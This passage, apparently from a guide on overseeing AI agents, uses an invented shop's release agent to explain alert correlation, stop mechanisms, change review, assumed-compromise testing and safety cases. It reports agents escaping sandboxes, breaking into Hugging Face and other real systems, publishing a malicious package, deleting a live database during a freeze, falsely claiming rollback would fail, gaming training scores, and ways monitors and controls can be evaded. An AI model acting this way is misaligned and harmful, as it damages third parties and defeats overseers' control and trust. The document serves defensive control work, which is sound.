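Correlating signals can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose the company raises an alert only when two detectors, one for identity records and one for network flows, both flag the same action. If each has the rates above and their errors are independent, together they catch 0.95², or 90 per cent, of the harmful actions, which is 9.0 a day. False alerts fall to 0.001² of a million actions, or one a day, so 90 per cent of alerts are real.

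In practice the detectors' mistakes are not independent. An emergency deployment at midnight, for example, can look odd to both. If the second detector reacts to 10 per cent of the harmless actions that set off the first, the company gets 100 false alerts a day and only about 8 per cent of its alerts are real, which is still nine times the share with the first detector alone. Requiring both signals also means that a component can avoid an alert by evading either detector, so the company shouldn't require both for an action that can do irreversible harm by itself.

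Companies can also correlate signals over time and across agents. Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, argues that the signals Hugging Face combined to find the intrusion were each only noise on their own. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends comparing activity across agent sessions, because signs such as shared credentials or repeated probing may look suspicious only together. This matters most for an operator with hundreds of agents, each of which may do only a small part of the harm.

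OpenAI reduces false alarms by checking in stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The first uses activation probes, small detectors that look for patterns in the model's internal activity. The probes take little compute, and OpenAI accepts many false alarms from them. A reviewing model then examines the flagged activity, and an investigating agent reads the full history of anything that still looks suspicious. In the invented example, a second stage that dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 95 per cent of the true ones would leave ten false alerts and nine true ones a day.

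Each stage can wrongly dismiss a real threat, so OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes clear for further review. In the example, the first stage misses one harmful action every two days, so the sample would contain a missed action about every 40 days. Sampling can show how much the first stage misses, but it is far too slow to prevent harm. According to NDTV Profit, frontier training runs and internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

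OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for all this monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. The shop rents its model, so it can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it could pay for a second model to review its agent's tool calls.

### Stopping a run

The number of false alarms also affects whether a person or an automatic system should decide when to stop a component. An automatic stop is much faster, but in the example it would interrupt harmless work 1,000 times a day. The shop has only one agent. If that agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the monitor has the same false-alarm rate, there will be about two false stops a day. If each delays work by 15 minutes, the shop can easily tolerate stopping the agent automatically and having an engineer restart it. For an automatic stop,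 the number of false alarms and the disruption each one causes matter more than the share of alerts that are false.

When a person has to decide, the shop should let any engineer on call stop the agent without asking a manager, because stopping it wrongly only delays a deployment, but the company could lose its database if the agent is wrongly allowed to continue. Restarting should need more authority than stopping. OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, but the company's new rule follows the same logic as this advice.

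IANS, a research and advisory firm for security staff, recommends deciding in advance which behaviour counts as an incident and how to respond. For the release agent, the list might include any attempt to use a credential it wasn't given, read backups or change its own permissions. Staff then wouldn't have to decide during an alert whether, for example, a port sweep is normal for this agent.

The shop's plan should state what happens when nobody answers an alert. For a high-privilege component, the safe choice is to stop it when the time for a decision runs out. In August OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff did not respond to a page within a short time.

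Control Room, the stop system that OpenAI announced in November, gives each research job an identifier. When the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to that software reusing recent results instead of checking every time. OpenAI put the check there because researchers constantly write and change their own code, so a stop mechanism inside that code would be unreliable. An agent could also interfere with it more easily, which is a good reason for any operator to put the stop outside the component.

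If Control Room goes down, all requests for model output fail until it returns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. It also reports that a monitoring model can order a stop by itself, and that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, which couldn't stop them.

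As Raj describes it, however, a stop cuts off only the model's output. It doesn't end the programs the agent has already started (its child processes) or cancel its credentials. If the release agent has just started a script that deletes old tables over ten minutes, the script will keep deleting them after the stop because it no longer needs the model. A deployment already waiting in the pipeline will also go ahead, and an outsider with a copy of the agent's token can keep using it.

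The time to stop therefore has to run until the component's last effect ends. If the shop stops the model's output in 35 seconds but the agent's token is valid for another hour, the time to stop is an hour. To stop the release agent completely, the shop would have to end the model's output, shut down the virtual machine and everything running in it, disable the agent's identity and cancel its waiting deployments. The shop can put all four steps in one script that any on-call engineer can run and the agent can't change.

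Stopping the agent can also do damage. If the stop interrupts a change to the database's layout, the web shop may fail until somebody repairs the database. The shop should have a separate job, outside the agent's control, that finishes or reverses such a change. Otherwise engineers will hesitate to use the stop, which adds to the time to decide.

### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught the July incident?

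In August OpenAI claimed that the monitoring it had deployed by then would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has since replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach.

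The claim is plausible, because the agents made little effort to hide their plans from anyone reading their reasoning. But the result is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the system, and it ran the test and reported the result itself. Replaying one harmful episode also doesn't show how often the same settings would interrupt harmless work. Even when the system raises an alert, somebody has to act on it to stop the harm.

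Even an alert 30-odd hours before the breach would have come after the agents had had some internet access for more than a day and a half. They first reached the internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before a Hugging Face worker first disclosed its configuration to them.

The larger improvement is probably in what OpenAI monitors. In March, its system for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*), so it could record harm but not prevent it. Before the July incident, OpenAI also didn't monitor all training runs and other workloads in which models used tools. By August, it required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation. In November, OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

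A company's reassurances can be true but misleading when its monitoring has gaps. On 20 July OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. On the same day it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement was about employees' use of one model, but the agents broke in during evaluations, where OpenAI did not yet have the same monitoring.

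The DNS incident of 20 September is better evidence than the replay because nobody had prepared for it. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged the access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This account also comes from OpenAI and covers only one case. The agent had already reached the internet, so the monitor limited the harm instead of preventing it. But human review began within 18 minutes of the access, which is much better than the 30-minute goal and far better than the response in July.

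The shop can collect this kind of evidence through drills, without waiting for an accident. Once a month, at a time the on-call engineers don't know in advance, a tester can use the release agent's identity to do something harmless that should raise an alarm, such as reading a dummy backup, and leave a small program running. The shop then measures the time until the program has ended and the agent's credentials no longer work. Some drills should take place on a Saturday night, because OpenAI's agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face over a weekend.

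## Who can change the component, its rights and its limits?

A drill tests the alarms and the stop script only as they are on that day. If an engineer later mutes a noisy alarm or gives the release agent a new tool, the drill's result no longer applies to the shop's system. Change management has to ensure that a second person checks every such change and that the agent can't make any itself.

### What counts as a change

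Companies usually review changes to code, but much of what determines an AI component's behaviour and reach sits elsewhere.

| What changes | How it can change without a code review |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the model behind a name that stays the same |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every task) | Someone edits it in a web form |
| Tools | A tool's supplier adds a function to it |
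| Memory | The component writes notes that it will read in later tasks |
| Permissions | An administrator adds rights to a group the component belongs to |
| Network rules | Someone opens a connection for another program on the same machine |
| Monitoring rules | Security staff raise a threshold to get fewer false alarms |
| Evaluation settings | An outside partner sets up the test environment |

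The model is the hardest of these to review. The shop's settings contain only the model's name, and no reviewer can interpret its weights line by line. If the settings specify the "latest" version, the provider can replace the model without changing any file the shop has reviewed.

Changing the model can change how often a system acts harmfully. Anthropic gave several of its models a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were safer in this exercise, but a later one might be less safe. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation.

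An operator should therefore specify an exact model version and repeat its tests before switching to another. Each test should be run several times, because a model that behaves well once may not do so again. An Anthropic research model that was breaking into a system stopped once it realised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record. A model that does harm in 30 per cent of runs has a 70 per cent chance of passing a single run and about a 3 per cent chance of passing ten in a row.

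### From proposal to release

Suppose the release agent has written new code for calculating delivery charges. It opens a pull request that contains the code, the reason for it and a way to undo it. Someone other than the author reviews the request and can refuse it. The approval should cover only the version the reviewer read, so the pipeline has to cancel the approval if the agent adds anything afterwards. The pipeline also shouldn't run the code with its own rights before the approval, which Hugging Face's pipeline did in July.

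Next, a program checks the change against fixed rules. It might reject any code that contains a password, or any setting that lets a role delete backups. The program checks every change equally thoroughly, but it finds only the problems its rules describe.

The build machine turns the approved code into a package, and a signing service adds a digital signature, a value calculated from the package's contents with a secret key. Production servers refuse any package whose signature doesn't match, so nobody can swap the package after signing. A signature doesn't show that the code is harmless, though. The signing service has to run where the agent can't read the key, which needs the same protection as login tokens, and it should accept only packages built from approved code. Each build should start on a fresh virtual machine so that code from one build can't tamper with the next.

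The pipeline then installs the package on one server in a hundred, and staff or software watch for problems before it goes any further. How long they need to watch depends on the fault. If the shop takes 20,000 orders a day, that server handles 200 of them. A fault that charges one customer in 500 twice has only a 33 per cent chance of appearing there on the first day (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰), but about a 94 per cent chance within a week. Released everywhere at once, it would hit 40 customers a day. (The order numbers are invented.)

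Staged release limits harm only when the harm grows with the number of servers running the code, so it doesn't help against a change that deletes the whole customer table, which one server can do.

### Emergency changes and drift

The web shop needs an emergency procedure. When the shop is down at three in the morning, engineers won't wait for a full review, and they will improvise if there isn't one. The procedure could let an engineer make a change with one colleague's approval by phone, using a separate identity whose rights expire after four hours. A full review would follow the next working day. The release agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency. Restarting after an emergency is also a change that needs a check, as OpenAI found when it resumed evaluations on 7 July while there was a usable route out.

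Emergency fixes that nobody reverses are a common source of configuration drift, the gap between the approved settings and those in force. A program can check for drift by comparing the two every hour, then either raise an alarm or restore the approved version. If the component can edit the approved version, it can make the two match, and the comparison will be useless.

Anthropic has described how drift built up in its training. Its models practise on automatically scored tasks called environments, and by spring 2026 the company was producing these faster than its systems could vet them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced this to several misconfigurations and found other problems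 in code that had become messy over time.

In April Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems, and staff had to recertify each fixed environment before it could return. Even so, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A new review process doesn't help much if reviewers can dismiss a warning without giving a good reason. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

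### Why an instruction is not a limit

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with Replit. Replit lets people create software by describing what they want. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

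The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The model read it, but the software around the model could still send a delete command. The database checked the credential on that command but had no record of the freeze. To enforce a freeze, the shop would have to suspend the release agent's right to deploy, withdraw its database credential, and set the pipeline to reject merges until an engineer lifts the freeze.

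Fortune reports that the agent said it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he then recovered the data himself.

The more useful explanation is that development and live use shared one database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now gives each published app its own production database. Separation would have protected Lemkin's live data even if the agent had ignored every warning. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

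Anthropic also relied on a statement in a prompt when it needed a setting that blocked internet access. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three of its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious package in the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

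Here the sentence was a false description, and it may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now thinks the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 generally kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

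The wrong setting also went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

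The company now asks outside evaluators to verify the network settings before every evaluation. They should also check that the task is solvable and have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording can't be false, but checking the settings is the measure that would have prevented the incidents.

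### When the component writes or approves changes

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a live system. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised in The Standard. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter, and a senior employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

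Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls" and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage in its cloud business.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro made the change. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the role's settings, but it is right that the role was too broad. Change management was also too weak if one tool could delete a live environment without a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

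The release agent must not control its own limits. It may propose a change to its permissions, network rules, monitors, stop script or model, but someone else has to approve and apply the change. It also must not be able to approve its own work under another identity, for instance by using an engineer's token.

Indirect control is harder to spot. If the agent can edit a script that runs on the build machine, it can use that machine's cloud role. Shared settings can also give it indirect control. Suppose the web shop and its monitoring software share one time-out setting. The agent raises it from five seconds to ten minutes so that a slow report can finish, and the monitor then waits ten minutes before it reports a silent sensor. A reviewer who knows only about the report would approve the change.

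An agent that writes the tests for its own code can make a faulty change pass. It can also affect production through a person who trusts it. After a later outage in its retail business, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The operator can find indirect control by tracing the access graph backwards from each limit, including every script, setting and test that determines what an identity does. If the search reaches anything the agent can modify, the agent has some control over the limit. A tester can check the result by using the agent's identity to propose a harmless but forbidden change, such as raising an alarm threshold by one, and seeing whether the pipeline refuses it.

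Using a second AI model as the reviewer only partly separates reviewer from author, because it may miss the same problems, especially if both are the same model. The author may also persuade it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An AI reviewer, like auto mode's classifier, should therefore not see the author's arguments, and a person should still have to approve any change to a limit.

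### Can human reviewers keep up?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its merged pull requests per engineer. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

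The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. If the 89 per cent also holds for early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

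The effect on quality looks surprisingly small. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects and incidents, and that a merge rate means little once review has become more lenient.

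The study does not show that AI review is safe for a high-privilege component either. Teams revert changes when they notice that something has broken. A change that gives the release agent another right breaks nothing, so it could stay in place unnoticed for years without affecting the revert rate. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new code bases and no limit on spending on AI tools.

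In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 per cent of merged pull requests written by people together with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects, and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests whether or not AI wrote them. The review rate for AI-written requests was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Whether code gets reviewed may therefore depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it.

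The evidence on delays is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge.

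DORA (2025), Google's research programme on software delivery, found that AI adoption now speeds up delivery but still makes it less stable, meaning that more releases fail or need repair. A passage quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) shows that the estimate compares what people with different levels of AI adoption report, so it isn't based on counted failures. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a higher volume of changes combined with weak testing and version control. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* attributes a 242.7 per cent increase in incidents per pull request to AI. This figure deserves less weight because it comes from Faros' own data and Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams.

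These findings are consistent with the flat revert rate, since a company can repair a failed release without reverting it. They suggest that an operator should limit changes to the number its reviewers can handle. Suppose the release agent proposes 40 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes, for a total of more than 13 hours. Two engineers with three hours each can review 18, so the shop has to cap the agent at 18 or let some changes through on automated checks alone.

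He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. The shop could let the agent correct the text of a product page without approval, but require approval for anything that affects payments, the database's layout or the agent's limits. The rules for which changes need approval also limit the agent, so it mustn't be able to edit them.

### What rollback cannot undo

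Rolling back the shop's code restores the old program but not the rows that the new program deleted. The shop needs a backup to recover those rows, and restoring it can remove newer data. On Replit, for example, a restore switches the database to the backup's data, and getting the newer data back requires help from Replit's support staff. If the shop restored last night's backup at noon, the morning's orders would disappear from the live database until someone put them back.

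The old code may not work after a rollback if the new version changed the layout of a table. Engineers can avoid this by adding the new columns first and removing the old ones only when they no longer need to be able to roll back. Rolling back settings can also restore a permission that the shop removed for good reason, so the shop should keep the history of the agent's limits separate from the history of its code.

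Rollback works best when all effects stay inside a system whose earlier state the operator has saved. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had learned to game its scoring, and resumed from a copy saved before it had done so. The effects of the malicious Python package, by contrast, reached a real security company. The public store's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then the model had taken the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

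The shop can't take back an email that a customer has read or a customer record that someone has stolen. It may recover a mistaken refund, but only if the customer or the bank cooperates. Each pull request should therefore state which effects a rollback would not undo. If a change can send messages or money, the shop could queue them for the first 30 minutes of each release stage, so that stopping the release also stops anything still in the queue.

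## What counts as evidence that the controls work?

The shop's rules for approving changes, like its other controls, could look complete on paper but fail the first time the release agent goes wrong. An auditor who asks whether they work might receive a policy, some settings, a month of logs or a test report, which differ greatly in what they can show.

### Grades of evidence

Take the rule that the release agent must not delete backups.

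| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Management wants to keep the agent away from the backups | Whether anyone has set this up |
| Live configuration | None of the agent's roles allows deletion | Whether the backup system obeys its settings, and whether the agent can obtain another role |
| Log of the control acting | The backup system refused a real request | Whether another request would succeed |
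| Test by insiders | The system refuses everything the staff thought of trying | Routes that the staff overlooked or preferred not to find |
| Assumed-compromise test by independent people with time and skill | How far they got with the agent's access | How far better attackers would get, or the same ones with more time |

Logs are easy to overrate because they record real events. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's connection. The log entry was good evidence that the firewall worked on the direct path, but no evidence that the sandbox would contain the agent, which then got out through the package store.

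A company that tests its controls still needs other evidence, because testers try a limited number of routes, while a program can check the live settings of every identity the company has. The age of the evidence also matters, so this morning's configuration may be more informative than a test from before the company last changed the model.

NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A, 2022) gives assessors three methods: examining documents, settings and logs; interviewing people; and testing a control by exercising it under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. The table leaves out interviews, but they can reveal gaps that don't appear in logs. At OpenAI, responders knew about the agents' message board in June, but the leaders in charge of detection and response did not. An assessor who had asked both groups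 the same question would have discovered this gap. At the shop, an assessor could ask tonight's on-call engineer how to stop the agent and see whether she has to look it up.

SP 800-53A also distinguishes tests by how much the tester knows about the inside of the system. The tester knows nothing in a basic test and a great deal in a comprehensive one. The release agent has read the shop's code, so only a comprehensive test gives the tester similar knowledge.

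Outsiders need enough access to use all three methods. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants people who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

### An assumed-compromise test, step by step

The shop requires a test in which two experienced testers have ten working days and all of the agent's credentials. How strong the result is as evidence depends on the details of the test.

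The testers start with all the access the agent has mid-deployment, including its tools, its memory and a program running on the build machine. Making them break in first would waste their time on a boundary the agent has already passed. Some attempts should start with more access, such as full control of the build machine, so that the testers also attack the outer controls.

The **forbidden goals** come from the harm rating. The testers try to delete the database and its backups, copy out more than 100 customer records, or change the agent's own limits. The shop sets up dummy backups and invented customers as targets, so that a successful attempt is unmistakable and does no harm.

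Testers given ten working days have about 80 hours, which an agent running around the clock uses up in less than three and a half days. OpenAI found that the longer its models worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. The testers' model should therefore run day and night, with at least as much computing power as the component gets.

The testers receive the source code, the settings, the access graph and a list of suspected weaknesses. If they fail only because they lacked a document, the organization learns little about its controls. They also need a model that won't refuse the work. The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigators could also block testers, so they may need special access or an open-weight model. The on-call engineers get no warning of the test.

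The shop records the furthest point the testers reach on the access graph, the time to detection and the time to stop. Suppose the testers read a secret they shouldn't have at 10:00, an alarm reaches an engineer at 10:50, and the last of their programs and credentials stops working at 11:40. Detection took 50 minutes, and stopping them took another 50. The shop should then give the testers new credentials and let them carry on. If they delete the dummy backups on the sixth day, the shop learns that its backups are safe only if it notices attackers and stops them first. A test that ended at the first alarm would not have shown this. The report should also list the failed attempts and name the control that stopped each one.

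**Safe limits.** *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that evaluating a highly capable agent can itself become high-risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. The shop should run its test on a copy of its systems that has no route to the live ones or the internet, with credentials that work only on the copy. Someone has to check for such routes just before the test starts, as Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to do. A person should watch the whole test and be able to stop it by a means the testers' model can't reach.

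Such limits can make a test less realistic. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* proposes a framework for these tests and recommends that researchers revise or reject it if it doesn't reduce unauthorised actions and containment time "without destroying evaluation utility". At the shop, the main risk to realism is that the copy's settings differ from the live ones. A clean result would then apply only to the copy, so the shop has to compare the two as part of the test.

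### Why the tester should be at least as capable as the component

A successful attack shows that a control has a flaw, whatever the attacker's skill, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed. If the testers use last year's model and the release agent runs on this year's, the agent may find a route that the testers couldn't, so a clean report could mislead. For the same reason, a pass is no longer good evidence once the agent's model is upgraded.

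A tester somewhat less skilled than the attacker may make up for the difference if given the source code and the access graph, which the attacker would have to work out alone. Nobody knows how to calculate how much help makes up for a given gap in skill, though, so this is a poor substitute for an equally skilled tester when one is available.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a control fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

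(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

If a control does not fail in about 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. This result supports the claim that the control fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

The shop wants its controls to fail in at most one of every 1,000 losses of control. To show that, it would need about 3,000 clean trials, which would take about 115 years if each took ten working days and they ran one after another. A single clean assumed-compromise test supports almost no claim about the failure rate, because the upper bound on that rate is still 95 per cent by the exact formula. Such a test is valuable for the routes it finds. The shop can run thousands of automated trials with little effort, but each would cover something much narrower, such as whether the backup system refuses one type of request.

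If a trial fails and the organisation repairs the fault, the count of trials starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system. If it leaves the fault in place and counts the failure, one failure in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on the failure rate.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 30 attacks ten times each has 300 results, but if every repeat of an attack ends the same way, those results count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

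Even a small change to the system can make a measured failure rate worthless. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with the prompt and software of a commercial product. A hypothetical model that breaks out in 0.5 per cent of runs with the commercial prompt has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without breaking out (0.995³⁰⁰). If somebody then replaces the prompt with a lighter one and the rate rises 100-fold, the model will break out in half of its runs.

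An attacker who adapts is a worse problem, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the trials, and the attacker looks for one that nobody has tried. A component may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI now recommends that developers track this. The rule is therefore reasonable for malfunctions if the trials resemble normal work, but 300 failed attacks don't put a limit on how often future attacks will succeed.

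### Continuous testing by the developer's own models

OpenAI argues in its report on the July incident that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because gaps open through human error or through several changes over days or weeks that each look unrelated to security. It therefore wants its own AI agents to keep trying to break its "key security invariants", which are statements that must always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet".

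In August, OpenAI was developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly. The tools were meant to test software, shared services and configuration together, because attackers combine small weaknesses that look harmless separately. The first assessments went through OpenAI's existing security teams, and more autonomous testing was planned. By November, this testing was continuous.

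An organization needs two kinds of testing. The first repeats the same check every hour. This catches a setting that has changed, but it finds no new attacks, and 1,000 repeats provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. The second uses an agent that searches freely. It may find new attacks, but a week without findings could mean either that the system is sound or that the agent has run out of new attacks to try.

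When OpenAI's models test OpenAI's controls, it is fair to doubt a clean result. The company benefits from one, the tester may share blind spots with the model it stands in for, and a model pursuing its own goals might find a way around the controls and not report it. These doubts don't apply to a reported flaw, because engineers can reproduce it, and it is real whatever the model's motives were. OpenAI's models reported many flaws during the September pause.

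Even so, METR and Redwood Research reported new ones three weeks after training had resumed. They may not have examined the same parts as OpenAI's agents. Still, OpenAI's own very large search had not removed the need for a different tester.

An operator can estimate how many flaws its testers have missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one tester finds 8 flaws, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. The testers have found 10 different flaws, so about two probably remain. Now suppose two copies of one model each find 8 flaws, 7 of them the same. The estimated total is 8 × 8 ÷ 7, or about 9, and they have found 9. The search looks complete, but the copies may have missed the same flaws. Adding a model from another developer therefore helps, as does planting a few known flaws and counting how many the tester reports.

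In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which mostly concern the models' alignment. METR will also assess monitoring, and Apollo will study whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that worked against its developers. None of the described tasks tests the network boundary, access rights or secrets.

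The agreements also limit what assessors may publish. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These disclosures at least let readers see where the evidence is thin.

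### Safety cases

Test reports, settings and logs need an argument that connects them to a conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the method is already common in aviation and nuclear power.

The author starts with one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The main claim might be that losing control of the release agent will not permanently destroy the shop's orders and accounts.

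| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no right to delete backups | This morning's effective permissions | A new role or group membership |
| The agent can't gain that right | The last assumed-compromise test | A better model, or a newly discovered flaw |
| Staff can restore the database from a backup | A timed practice run | A change to the database's layout |

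Setting out the claims this way shows that the middle one is the weakest. It rests on a test whose result may no longer hold after the next upgrade, so the shop should spend its effort there.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

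The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For containment, OpenAI recommends using copies of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could reach. The developer first has to analyse whether that test is safe. It should also store transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this type of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

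*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary in Chinese by 卜, describes how a training run is reviewed. A member of another team looks for holes in the training team's argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate it, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect at once.

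This plan for pausing may be the most useful part. Earlier in September an agent had reached the internet through DNS, although OpenAI had assumed in its safety case for the training that it couldn't. The safety case didn't prevent the failure, but a company that has written down its assumptions can tell at once which discovery should stop the work.

The same blogger, thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a control blocks it, but did not find this rule in the guidelines. Counting attempts would improve the evidence, because a blocked attempt shows both that the control worked once and that the component is trying to get past its restrictions, which raises the expected rate of dangerous events.

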